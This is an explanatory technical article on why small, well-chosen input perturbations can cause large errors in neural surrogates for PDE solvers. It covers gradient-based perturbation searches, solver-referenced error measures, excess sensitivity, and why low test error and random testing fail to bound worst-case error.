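# Why small input changes cause large errors in neural networks used for scientific computing

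## Neural surrogates and small input changes

Scientists and engineers often have to solve the same equation many times with different inputs, such as a new initial state of the atmosphere, a new wing shape, or a new arrangement of atoms. A numerical solver calculates each answer directly, which can be slow. A neural surrogate is a trained neural network that replaces the solver, or another slow scientific calculation, and gives an approximate answer much faster. Many surrogates are accurate on inputs that resemble their training data, but some of these give badly wrong answers after a small, well-chosen change to the input, even where the true solution barely changes.

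### A solver and its replacement

Take a thin rod of length 1 whose two ends stay at temperature zero. The temperature $u(x,t)$ at place $x$ and time $t$ follows the heat equation,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \alpha \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}.$$

A point warms up when its neighbours are on average warmer than it is, and $\alpha$ sets how fast. In *StablePDENet*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built surrogates for this problem with $\alpha = 0.01$ and times from 0 to 1. The input is the initial temperature $a$, sampled at 101 evenly spaced points (the "sensors"). The output is the temperature along the rod at later times.

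A finite-difference solver, the kind that supplied their correct answers, stores the temperature at grid points and moves forward in short time steps. In the simplest scheme of this kind, each step replaces the temperature $u_i$ at point $i$ by

$$u_i + \frac{\alpha\,\Delta t}{\Delta x^2}\left(u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1}\right).$$

With 101 points the spacing $\Delta x$ is 0.01, and this scheme is stable only if the time step $\Delta t$ is at most 0.005, so it needs at least 200 steps. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points and quadruples the number of steps, for eight times the work. The extra work hardly matters for a rod, but it matters a great deal for a turbulent flow in two or three dimensions. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) explains that coarse grids are fast but inaccurate while fine grids are accurate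 but slow, and that designing something like an airfoil can take thousands of solves.

The solution operator, written $S$, maps each input $a$ to its true solution. A reference solver is a numerical method trusted enough that its output is treated as $S(a)$. The surrogate, written $G$, is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that $G(a)$ is close to $S(a)$. After training, a single pass through the network gives the answer. Li and colleagues report that their network took 0.005 seconds on one flow problem with a 256 × 256 grid, compared with 2.2 seconds for the conventional solver. But nothing in that pass enforces the rule that heat flows from warm to cold, so the output follows the rule only as far as training has made it do so.

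The heat equation is a good test case because fine ripples in the input almost vanish from the true solution. Any initial temperature curve that is zero at the ends is a sum of sine waves $\sin(n\pi x)$, and each wave shrinks by the factor $e^{-\alpha n^2 \pi^2 t}$. By time 1, the broadest wave ($n=1$) keeps 91% of its height, the fifth keeps about 8%, and the tenth keeps 0.005%. A network has to learn this damping from training and may learn it imperfectly. In *Method of Manufactured Learning for Solver-free Training of Neural Operators* (2025), which covers a periodic version of the same equation, the network's errors were concentrated in the regions where high-frequency components decay fast.

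### The kinds of network

Huang and colleagues used a DeepONet, a design that dates from *DeepONet* (2019). It has two parts. The branch network takes the 101 sensor values and turns them into a list of coefficients $b_j$; the trunk network takes a place and time and returns the values of as many basis functions $t_j$. The predicted temperature is the sum of the products,

$$G(a)(x,t) = \sum_j b_j(a)\, t_j(x,t),$$

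plus a constant. A change to the initial temperature can reach the output only through the coefficients.

The Fourier neural operator of Li and colleagues works on the whole field at once. Each layer splits the field into waves with a Fourier transform, discards the high frequencies, multiplies the remaining ones by learned weights and transforms back. The layer then adds a pointwise linear transformation of its original input and applies a nonlinear function. DeepONets and Fourier neural operators are both called neural operators because they are networks trained to approximate a solution operator.

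A physics-informed network is one whose training takes the governing equation into account. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) introduced the name. Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. For the rod, the residual is $\partial u/\partial t - \alpha\,\partial^2 u/\partial x^2$, and training also reduces any mismatch at the two ends and at time zero. Huang and colleagues trained their DeepONet this way, using 1,000 initial temperature curves and no solved examples.

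Other surrogates replace calculations of a different sort.

- A learned interatomic potential takes the positions and types of a set of atoms and returns their energy, and the forces follow from the derivative of that energy with respect to the positions. It stands in for density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method whose cost, as *BLIPs* (2025) notes, grows with the cube of the number of electrons.
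- A machine-learned weather model predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead. AIFS, the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), takes the current state and the one six hours earlier and predicts the state six hours later. For longer forecasts it takes its own output as the next input, a procedure called rollout, which *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the model has run operationally beside the centre's physics-based system since 25 February 2025.
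- An image-reconstruction network turns scanner measurements into a picture. The measurements are $y = Ax$, where $x$ is the image and $A$ describes the scanner: a sampled Fourier transform for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), a set of sums along lines for computed tomography (CT). The network takes $y$ and returns an estimate of $x$.

### Measuring a change and its effect

A perturbation $\delta$ is a change added to the input, so that the network receives $a + \delta$ instead of $a$. For the rod, $\delta$ is a list of 101 numbers. There are two common ways to state its size, the largest change at any point and the root-mean-square change over the grid:

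$$\|\delta\|_{\max} = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_{\mathrm{rms}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{101}\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The maximum and root-mean-square sizes of an input change can differ widely. If one sensor reads 0.05 too high and the rest are right, the maximum is 0.05 but the root-mean-square size is only about 0.005. If every sensor is off by 0.05, up or down, both are 0.05. A limit of 0.05 on the maximum therefore allows far more total disturbance than one faulty sensor would cause.

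Papers also differ in what they call a "small" change. *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) moves the atoms of a methane molecule by about 1% of their coordinates. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), a study of neural operators for a simple fluid equation, perturbs the input with a smooth bump that covers about 30% of the grid and can reach 30–60% of the input's typical peak. A large error is much more surprising after the first change than after the second.

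The gain is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change that caused it:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\|G(a+\delta) - G(a)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

The same formula with $S$ in place of $G$ gives the gain of the true solution. In the rod at time 1, the true gain is 0.91 for the broadest sine wave, which is the largest for any perturbation, and 0.00005 for the tenth. If a network's output changed by 0.5 in response to a tenth-wave perturbation of size 0.05, its gain would be 10, while the true gain is nearly zero.

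For very small perturbations, the gains at a given input all follow from the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. If the input and output are the initial and final temperatures at 101 points, $J$ has 101 rows and 101 columns, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the final temperature at point $i$ changes with the initial temperature at point $j$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by approximately $J\delta$, and the largest possible gain, in the root-mean-square measure, is the largest singular value of $J$. The heat equation is linear, so its true Jacobian is the same for every initial temperature. A network's Jacobian usually varies from input to input, so a network with small gains at one input may have large gains at another. The largest gain anywhere in a stated region is the Lipschitz constant for that region.

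Accuracy is a separate matter from gain. The relative error at an input is

$$\frac{\|G(a) - S(a)\|}{\|S(a)\|},$$

and the test error is the average error over held-out inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs. Huang and colleagues tested their physics-informed DeepONet on 2,000 initial temperature curves and found an average relative error of 1.2%. No perturbation enters that average. Once there is a perturbation, the correct answer changes too, so a fair test has to run the reference solver again and compare $G(a+\delta)$ with $S(a+\delta)$.

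### Crafting a perturbation

The worst-case perturbation is the one that causes the largest error within a stated size limit $\varepsilon$. The usual way to look for it is to follow the gradient of the error. Random perturbations work poorly because there are 101 directions to combine and most combinations have little effect. Let $E$ be the error at the current input. Its gradient $\nabla_a E$ is a list of 101 numbers, one per sensor, each giving the rate at which the error rises as that sensor's reading rises. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives with respect to the weights during training, also gives derivatives with respect to the input with little extra computation.

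The solver's answer depends on the input as well, and this adds a term. For half the squared error, Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, gives the gradient as

$$(J_G - J_S)^{\top}\left(G(a) - S(a)\right),$$

where $J_G$ and $J_S$ are the Jacobians of the network and the solver. Many solvers do not supply $J_S$. In that case one can leave it out of the gradient and still recompute the solver's answer at every step, which keeps the error itself correct but makes the search direction less exact.

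Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_a E).$$

Each sensor value changes by the full allowance $\varepsilon$, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. If the error were a linear function of the input, no other change within this limit would increase it more. The increase can be large because many small effects add up. For example, if each of 101 sensors has a gradient of magnitude 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, choosing every sign correctly raises the error by about 0.5. With random signs, the effects mostly cancel, and the error typically changes by about 0.05. The ratio between these two changes is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be a thousand on a grid of a million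 points.

Real networks are not linear, and the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method, repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left[\delta^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_a E(a+\delta^{(k)})\right)\right].$$

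Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which brings the perturbation back inside the limit. When the limit is on the maximum change, projecting just means clipping each of the 101 numbers to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. When it is on the root-mean-square change, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it has grown too large. (The name says "descent" although the search climbs, because it amounts to descent on the negative of the error.)

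PGD can stop at a local peak, so careful users restart it from several random points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height, but noted that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist. A crafted perturbation shows that the worst-case error is at least as large as the error it causes. Failing to find a harmful perturbation is weaker evidence that none exists, particularly after a short search.

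The result also depends on which error the search maximizes and which perturbation shapes it allows. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues ran 40 steps that pushed the network's output away from the original solution $S(a)$, then measured the error against the solution recomputed for the perturbed input. For the rod, these two solutions differ little because the true solution hardly responds to fine ripples. Their limit on the maximum change lets values at neighbouring sensors jump in opposite directions, and they call the test conservative and say it does not represent smooth measurement noise. For another equation, they built the perturbation from ten smooth waves instead.

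### From image classifiers to scientific models

The question began with image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether a network that classifies images well gives the same answer when an image changes too slightly for a person to notice. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, measured it as a root-mean-square change per pixel, and named the resulting images "adversarial examples". That name and the term "attack" for the search are still used, although in scientific computing there is usually no attacker and the search serves as a measurement.

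Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) showed in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* that tiny perturbations can put false features into the MRI and CT images that some neural networks reconstruct. They contrasted this with classification, where the output has to jump from one label to another somewhere, so some inputs will always be close to a jump. Image reconstruction has known methods that are accurate and vary continuously with the measurements, so the task itself cannot explain a network's instability. They ran such a method alongside each network as a check.

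Adesoji and Chen (2022) studied the same question for solution operators in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, which they describe as the first study of its kind. They applied PGD to three fluid problems and measured how quickly the gap between the network's output and the solver's grows as the allowed perturbation increases. For two of the problems, they could not run the solver on the perturbed input because the network worked on a coarser grid. They instead used the solution for the most similar of several thousand precomputed inputs, so those two comparisons are approximate.

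In December 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the weakness is general. They applied FGSM, and random noise of equal size for comparison, to networks for global weather, molecular energies and forces, flow around airfoils, the properties of hot quark matter, and antenna beam selection for mobile phones. Sun later asked which error a test should measure when changing the input also changes the correct answer. Huang and colleagues (January 2026) and *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (April 2026) address how to train a neural operator so that its response to a perturbation stays close to the solver's.

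## Separating the network's sensitivity from the problem's own

Altering a few pixels in a photograph of a panda doesn't change the correct label, so a classifier that changes its label has made a mistake. With a surrogate, changing the input changes the physical problem, so the correct solution can change too. If the true solution changes a lot, an accurate network's output must change just as much. A large change in output is therefore an error only to the extent that it differs from the change in the true solution.

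### The response identity

The error operator $E$ is the difference between the surrogate and the solution operator:

$$E(a) = G(a) - S(a).$$

So $G = S + E$ at every input. Writing this out at $a+\delta$ and at $a$, and subtracting, gives

$$G(a+\delta) - G(a) = \big[S(a+\delta) - S(a)\big] + \big[E(a+\delta) - E(a)\big].$$

The left side is the network's response to the perturbation. The first bracket is the true response, which comes from the physics. The second bracket is the excess sensitivity, which is the network's response minus the true response. Its size divided by $\|\delta\|$ is the excess gain. The identity is exact for perturbations of any size and requires no assumptions about the network or the equation.

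Excess sensitivity is different from error. If a network's predicted temperatures are 0.1 too high for every input, it has no excess sensitivity, because $E(a+\delta)$ and $E(a)$ are equal. If its predictions are exactly right at $a$ but 0.1 too high at $a+\delta$, all of the error at $a+\delta$ is excess.

If the true gain in some region is at most $C_S$ and the excess gain is at most $C_E$, then by the triangle inequality the network's gain there is at most $C_S + C_E$. The inequality also implies that the network's gain and the true gain differ by at most the excess gain, so a network whose gain is far above the true gain must have a large excess gain. This happened in the heat-equation test of Huang and colleagues, where a crafted perturbation produced a gain of 9.6 in the network and 0.11 in the true solution. A perfect surrogate has $E = 0$ everywhere, so its gain equals the true gain,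 even if the true gain is large.

### A problem near resonance

The Helmholtz equation shows how large the true gain can become. In one dimension it is

$$-u'' - \kappa^2 u = f, \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0.$$

It describes, for example, the steady vibration of a string with fixed ends under a force that oscillates at a single frequency. The functions $f$ and $u$ are the patterns of force and displacement along the string, and the wavenumber $\kappa$ is proportional to the driving frequency. The string has natural frequencies at $\kappa = \pi, 2\pi, 3\pi$ and so on, and it vibrates strongly when the driving frequency is close to one of them.

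Huang and colleagues built the force from ten sine waves, $\phi_n(x) = \sqrt{2}\sin(n\pi x)$, with a coefficient for each. Differentiating a sine wave twice gives $-\phi_n'' = (n\pi)^2\phi_n$, so a force $\phi_n$ produces the displacement $\phi_n / \big((n\pi)^2 - \kappa^2\big)$. The gain of wave $n$ is

$$\frac{1}{\left|(n\pi)^2 - \kappa^2\right|}.$$

The equation is linear and the waves do not mix, so the largest of the ten gains is the exact worst gain for any perturbation made from these waves. They chose three values of $\kappa$ that approach $3\pi$:

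| Wavenumber $\kappa$ | Gain of the third wave (the worst gain) | Largest gain among the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5\pi$ | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| $3\pi + 0.5$ | 0.103 | 0.017 |
| $3\pi + 0.1$ | 0.528 | 0.020 |

The third wave's gain rises seventeenfold while the others stay small. At exactly $\kappa = 3\pi$, the equation has no solution if the force contains any of the third wave. The gain converts a force into a displacement, so the fact that 0.528 is below 1 has no special meaning. At $\kappa = 3\pi + 0.1$, adding 1% of the third wave to a force that consists only of the tenth changes the true solution by 4.7 times its original size.

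At $\kappa = 3\pi + 0.1$, an accurate surrogate must be as sensitive as the problem itself. Suppose its gain were kept below 0.031, the correct limit at $\kappa = 3.5\pi$. For two forces whose third coefficients differ by 1, the true solutions differ by 0.528 but the network's outputs differ by at most 0.031. The two errors therefore differ by at least 0.49, so at least one must exceed 0.24, which is about the size of a typical solution in this data. This is why Huang and colleagues reject training that simply penalises any change in the output. Two networks that they trained on perturbed inputs had largest gains of 0.506 and 0.514, slightly below the exact value. At $\kappa = 3.5\pi$, the same gains would be a serious fault because they would exceed the correct limit by at least 0.47.

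Comparing the two gains is only a partial check, because a response can have the right size but the wrong shape. At $\kappa = 3.5\pi$, Huang and colleagues applied a crafted perturbation of up to 5% of the force's size. The true gain was 0.01425. An ordinary physics-informed DeepONet came close, with a gain of 0.01401, but its excess gain was 0.0035, about a quarter of the true gain. Another network, trained to limit excess sensitivity, matched the true gain less closely, at 0.0128, but had about half the excess gain, 0.0018.

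Resonance also makes it harder to keep the excess small. Write $A$ for the left side of the equation, so that $Au = -u'' - \kappa^2 u$. A physics-informed network leaves a residual $r = A\,G(f) - f$, which equals $A\,E(f)$ because $A\,S(f) = f$. If the network's output is zero at both ends, the error in each wave is the residual in that wave multiplied by the wave's gain. A residual of 0.01 in the third wave gives an error of 0.0003 at $\kappa = 3.5\pi$ and 0.005 at $\kappa = 3\pi + 0.1$. If a perturbation changes the residual by a small amount, the error can change by up to the worst gain times that amount. Near resonance, a physics-informed network therefore needs a much smaller residual to reach the same accuracy.

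### Three measures of error under perturbation

Sun distinguishes three quantities that a test could report after perturbing the input:

- **Distance from the clean prediction:** $L_1 = \|G(a+\delta) - G(a)\|$, which needs only the network.
- **Distance from the clean solution:** $L_2 = \|G(a+\delta) - S(a)\|$, which needs one solver run at the original input.
- **Solver-referenced error:** $L_3 = \|G(a+\delta) - S(a+\delta)\|$, which needs the solver to run again on the perturbed input.

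The string at $\kappa = 3\pi + 0.1$ shows how they can disagree. Perturbing the force by 0.1 in the third wave moves the true solution by 0.053. We can compare three imaginary surrogates. The first is perfect. The second is exactly right at the original input but does not respond to the perturbation. The third responds perfectly but always has an error of 0.020 in the first wave.

| Quantity | Perfect | Unresponsive | Constant error |
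|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clean prediction, $L_1$ | 0.053 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Distance from clean solution, $L_2$ | 0.053 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Solver-referenced error, $L_3$ | 0 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| Excess sensitivity | 0 | 0.053 | 0 |

Both distances from a clean reference rank the first two surrogates in the wrong order, because they penalize a correct response to the perturbation and fail to penalize a missing one. The solver-referenced error ranks those two correctly. But it also includes any error the network had before the perturbation, so the 0.020 in the last column is not evidence of instability unless it is compared with the error at the original input. Even the increase in error can understate the excess, because the error introduced by the perturbation may partly cancel the error that was already there. Calculating the excess requires the network's and the solver's outputs at both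 inputs.

The choice between $L_2$ and $L_3$ matters little when the true solution hardly changes, as with fine ripples in the rod's temperature. When the true solution responds strongly, the extra solver runs are necessary, but they are slow. In Sun's tests on the Burgers equation, one search step for a batch of 50 inputs took 0.008 seconds when the target was $L_1$ and 0.63 seconds when it was $L_3$ with the solver's derivatives included.

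### What happens when a search maximises each one

Sun ran searches that maximised $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_3$ and judged all of them by $L_3$, with the solver rerun on the final perturbed input. The surrogates were Fourier neural operators for three problems:

- The Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow, with viscosity 0.001 on 1,024 grid points. The input is the initial velocity and the output is the velocity at time 1. There were 50 test inputs and 100 search steps.
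- Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through porous ground. The input is a map of permeability with only two values, 3 and 12, and the output is the pressure. The budget is the number of grid cells that the search may switch from one value to the other. There were 20 test inputs and 100 steps.
- Two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow with viscosity $10^{-5}$ on a 256 × 256 grid. The search perturbs the initial vorticity (the local rate of spin), and the score is the error in the last predicted frame. There were 20 test inputs and 50 steps.

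The table gives the mean solver-referenced error at the smallest and largest budgets. The problems use different units, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Problem and budget | Search maximises $L_1$ | Search maximises $L_2$ | Search maximises $L_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 cells | 0.0254 | 0.0256 | 0.0307 |
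| Darcy, 875 cells | 0.0288 | 0.0309 | 0.0771 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 |

A search that maximises the quantity used for scoring should win, but the other searches achieved surprisingly little on Burgers. The mean error was 0.105 before any perturbation. Eight times the budget did not help the $L_1$ and $L_2$ searches, which both ended slightly below that error. Someone who tested this network with either search and then reran the solver would have concluded that it was stable. The $L_3$ search raised the error to 0.726 and beat the other two on all 50 inputs. These figures are squared errors summed over the grid, so the sevenfold increase means that the typical error at a point grew by a factor of about 2.6. The perturbation was small, about 0.03 per grid point on initial velocities that range from 0 to 1.

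In one Navier–Stokes case with a budget of 32, the $L_3$ search raised the error from 34.8 to 263.9. These values are not squared, so the error itself became 7.6 times as large. The $L_1$ search did better on Navier–Stokes than on Burgers, but on average it still did much worse than the $L_3$ search.

A search that reruns the solver at every step but leaves out the solver's derivatives can fail to increase the error. When Sun tried this on the Burgers equation at budget 1.0, the error ended at 0.087, again below its starting value. Using the nearest of 20,000 stored solutions as the reference, much as Adesoji and Chen did, gave 0.185. The full $L_3$ search is not guaranteed to find the worst case either. At the largest Navier–Stokes budget, a version that dropped some of the solver's derivatives reached a slightly higher mean error, 329.9 against 324.6.

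The Jacobians explain the failures on Burgers. For a small perturbation $\delta$, $L_1$ is approximately $\|J_G\,\delta\|$, so maximising it leads towards the input direction to which the network is most sensitive. An accurate network is most sensitive to the same direction as the solver. Sun computed these directions at five Burgers inputs and found that the network's and the solver's leading directions were only about 5 degrees apart, with largest gains of 3.9 for the network and 4.1 for the solver. Moving the input in this direction changes both outputs greatly, but in nearly the same way. This shared change cancels in the error operator's Jacobian, $J_E = J_G - J_S$. Its largest gain was only 0.87, in a direction 74 degrees from the network's leading direction.

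By contrast, the leading direction of a DeepONet for a more viscous Burgers problem was almost the same as that of its error operator and very different from the solver's. Most of the network's largest response therefore came from the network rather than the problem, and a perturbation that moved its output far from the clean prediction would also move it far from the solver's output. A network's own sensitivity becomes a poorer guide to where it will fail as the network follows the solver more closely.

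### The direction in which the error grows fastest

The leading singular direction of $J_E$ is the input change that alters the error most. It is usually not the one that makes the error largest. Let $e = E(a)$ be the error at the original input. For a small perturbation the new error is approximately $e + J_E\,\delta$, and half its squared size is

$$\tfrac12\|e + J_E\delta\|^2 = \tfrac12\|e\|^2 + (J_E^{\top} e)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\|J_E\delta\|^2.$$

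When $\delta$ is small enough, the last term is negligible beside the middle one. For a fixed size of $\delta$, the middle term is largest when $\delta$ points along $J_E^{\top} e$, the transposed Jacobian of the error operator applied to the current error. This vector is the gradient that an $L_3$ search follows, and the increase along it is $\|\delta\|$ times its length. A change to the error at right angles to $e$ barely lengthens $e$, and a change opposite to $e$ shortens it. The leading singular direction does not account for this because it maximises only the last term.

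A case with two inputs and two outputs makes the difference concrete. Let the current error be $e = (1, 0)$, and let

$$J_E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading singular direction is the second input, with gain 3. Changing that input by 0.1 gives the error $(1, 0.3)$, whose length is 1.04. But $J_E^{\top}e = (1, 0)$ points along the first input, and changing that input by 0.1 gives $(1.1, 0)$, whose length is 1.10. The first input has a smaller gain but increases the error more because its effect is in the same direction as the existing error. For changes larger than 0.25, the second input increases the error more, since the last term grows with the square of the perturbation.

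In general, $J_E^{\top}e$ is a mixture of all the singular directions, each weighted by its gain times the component of the current error along its output pattern. The mixture is close to the leading direction only if that direction's weight dominates. If the current error is zero, $J_E^{\top}e$ vanishes and the leading singular direction is the worst one for small perturbations.

Sun compared these directions with the perturbations that the $L_3$ search found for Burgers' equation, using six networks and 25 inputs for each. On average, the perturbations were about 39 degrees from $J_E^{\top}e$ and 75 degrees from the leading singular direction. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so 39 degrees is strong agreement.

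The length of $J_E^{\top}e$ also predicted how much a search would increase the error. At a Burgers budget of 0.005, its correlation with the increase was 0.997 (on logarithmic scales), compared with 0.96 for the largest gain of $J_E$ and −0.27 for the network's own largest gain. By a budget of 0.4, the first two correlations had fallen to about 0.6. On Navier–Stokes, Sun tested 20 inputs on one network. As the budget grew from 8 to 64, the correlation for $J_E^{\top}e$ fell from 0.90 to 0.63, while that for the network's own largest gain rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Derivatives at the original input describe behaviour only near that input, and the larger perturbations went beyond that range.

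## Why a low test error does not rule out large deviations

A surrogate can have small errors on thousands of held-out inputs and a large error at another input very close to one of them. The test error is an average, so a large error that affects few inputs hardly changes it.

### Average error and largest error

Let $P$ be the distribution that the training inputs come from, and let $Q$ be a different distribution that the surrogate meets in use, for example one with noisier measurements. In terms of the error operator $E = G - S$, three quantities describe how wrong the surrogate is:

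- The average error on the training distribution is $R_P = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\|E(a)\|^2}$. A test on held-out inputs estimates it. (This is a root-mean-square average, which is easier to work with here than the plain mean.)
- The average error on the shifted distribution is $R_Q = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\|E(a)\|^2}$.
- The largest error within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an input $a$ is $M_\varepsilon(a) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|E(a+\delta)\|$. The worst-case perturbation produces this error.

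A low $R_P$ limits how often large errors occur. Errors above a threshold $t$ affect at most a fraction $(R_P/t)^2$ of the inputs, so if $R_P$ is 0.01, errors above 1 affect at most one input in 10,000. But $R_P$ doesn't limit how large those errors are or how close the affected inputs are to ordinary ones.

If no set of inputs is more than $K$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then $R_Q \le \sqrt{K}\,R_P$. If $Q$ includes inputs that $P$ never produces, no such $K$ exists and $R_P$ does not limit $R_Q$.

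$M_\varepsilon(a)$ bounds the average error under any noise that moves $a$ by at most $\varepsilon$. A low average error under random noise does not bound $M_\varepsilon(a)$, because the error can still be large in one particular direction. $M_\varepsilon(a)$ also does not bound the error at inputs more than $\varepsilon$ from $a$. The strongest property is uniform accuracy, which means that the error is at most some $\eta$ at every input in a region. All three quantities are then at most $\eta$, as long as the distributions and the perturbed inputs stay inside the region.

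### A steep ripple and a rare failure

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the surrogate's error is

$$E(x) = 0.01\,\sin(10{,}000\,x).$$

The slope of this error is $100\cos(10{,}000\,x)$, which reaches 100, so the excess gain can be 100 for a tiny perturbation. But the error always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so no perturbation can change it by more than 0.02. From a trough to the next peak, a distance of about 0.0003, the excess gain is 64. For a perturbation of 0.05, it cannot exceed 0.4. A steep error operator is therefore not enough to make a surrogate deviate far, although the steepness matters if another calculation differentiates the surrogate's output.

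The same limit holds for any surrogate. If the error is at most $\eta$ at both $a$ and $a+\delta$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|E(a+\delta) - E(a)\| \le \|E(a+\delta)\| + \|E(a)\| \le 2\eta.$$

A uniformly small error bounds the excess deviation. If the error at $a$ is $e$ and the excess deviation is $D$, the error at $a+\delta$ is at least $D - e$. A large excess deviation from an accurate prediction therefore requires a large error at the perturbed input. For example, a surrogate with an error of 0.01 at $a$ and an excess deviation of 1 must have an error of at least 0.99 at $a+\delta$. Sun's solver-referenced search found nearby inputs with large errors for Navier–Stokes flow.

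The average test error can be low even when the error on rare inputs is large. Suppose the error is 1 on one millionth of the inputs and zero on the rest. The root-mean-square error is then $\sqrt{10^{-6}\times 1^2} = 0.001$. If the error on the other inputs is 0.01 instead of zero, the rare failures raise the root-mean-square error from 0.01 to only 0.01005. A test set of 1,000 random inputs contains none of the failures with probability $(1-10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.999$. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the test set would need about 3 million inputs, each requiring its own solver run.

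A shift in the inputs can expose the failures. If the surrogate is exact outside the failing region and 1% of the inputs in use fall inside it, the root-mean-square error rises from 0.001 to 0.1. Inputs in this region have become 10,000 times as common, and the error has grown by the square root of that factor, 100, which is the maximum under the bound on $R_Q$.

A region that contains one millionth of the inputs can still be wide. In 101 dimensions, one for each sensor on the rod, a cube with sides of length 0.87 has one millionth of the volume of a cube with sides of length 1. Shortening every side by 13% removes almost all the volume because the reductions multiply across dimensions.

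### What random testing can establish

In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the worst-case error random tests miss. They simulated a Fourier neural operator whose Fourier layers run on optical hardware. They left the inputs unperturbed and varied 32 hardware settings, such as the alignment of the optical parts, within manufacturing tolerances. Varying these settings changes the network's calculation, but it poses the same statistical problem as perturbing the inputs, which is to find the worst point in a space with many dimensions.

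In all 120 trained models, a targeted search found settings with a larger error than any of 1,000 random settings, by a factor of 1.06 to 2.71. For one model on each of four tasks, the largest error among 100,000 random settings was only 47–68% of the error that the search had found. Random testing did better when it put every setting at one end of its permitted range. With as many trials as the search, it then came within 10% of the search's result in 8 of 24 models.

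Extrapolating from the random results was also unreliable. Roy and colleagues fitted a standard statistical curve to the largest 1% of the random errors. On two of the four tasks, the curve implied a maximum possible error smaller than an error the search had already found.

In nuclear safety analysis, analysts can run 59 random cases and take the largest result as their limit. Since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05, they can be 95% confident that this limit is higher than at least 95% of all possible results. But this method does not restrict how far the remaining results can exceed the limit. Similarly, in a heat-exchanger task, 11 of 39 models kept the error in mean pressure below 1% for all 1,000 random settings but exceeded 1% at settings found by a search.

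### Why samples rarely guarantee accuracy everywhere

One way to prove uniform accuracy is to show that the training inputs leave no large gaps. Suppose the error is at most $\eta$ at every training input and has Lipschitz constant $L_E$, and every input in the region is within $h$ of a training input. Then the error is at most $\eta + L_E h$ throughout the region. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) uses an argument of this kind for a model's gradients, but notes that it is hard to apply because the Lipschitz constants involved are rarely available for a trained network and checking $h$ takes a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions.

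Making $h$ small also takes many samples. Putting every point of a $d$-dimensional unit cube within 0.05 of a sample in each coordinate requires at least $10^d$ samples. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) explains that sample points must leave no large holes to be optimal for controlling the largest error, but can be optimal for some average errors even with larger holes.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, proved that no training method can escape this cost in general. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

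- The unknown function takes $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number.
- The only information about it is that it belongs to a class that includes every ReLU network of a certain size, meaning a network that replaces negative values with zero between its layers. The networks have $L$ layers (at least three), each up to $3d$ units wide, and no weight larger than $c$.
- The training method may obtain the function's exact value at $m$ points. It may choose each point after seeing the earlier values, and it may use randomness.

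If a method recovers every function in the class with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, then

$$m \ge \left(\frac{\Omega}{32d}\right)^{d}\varepsilon^{-d}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{c^L (3d)^{L-1}}{48}.$$

Halving the permitted error multiplies this minimum number of samples by $2^d$, which is 32,768 for 15 inputs. With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights up to 2 and a permitted error of 1/1024, the minimum is about $10^{160}$. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) had already established the $\varepsilon^{-d}$ growth for functions that networks approximate well, but without explicit constants.

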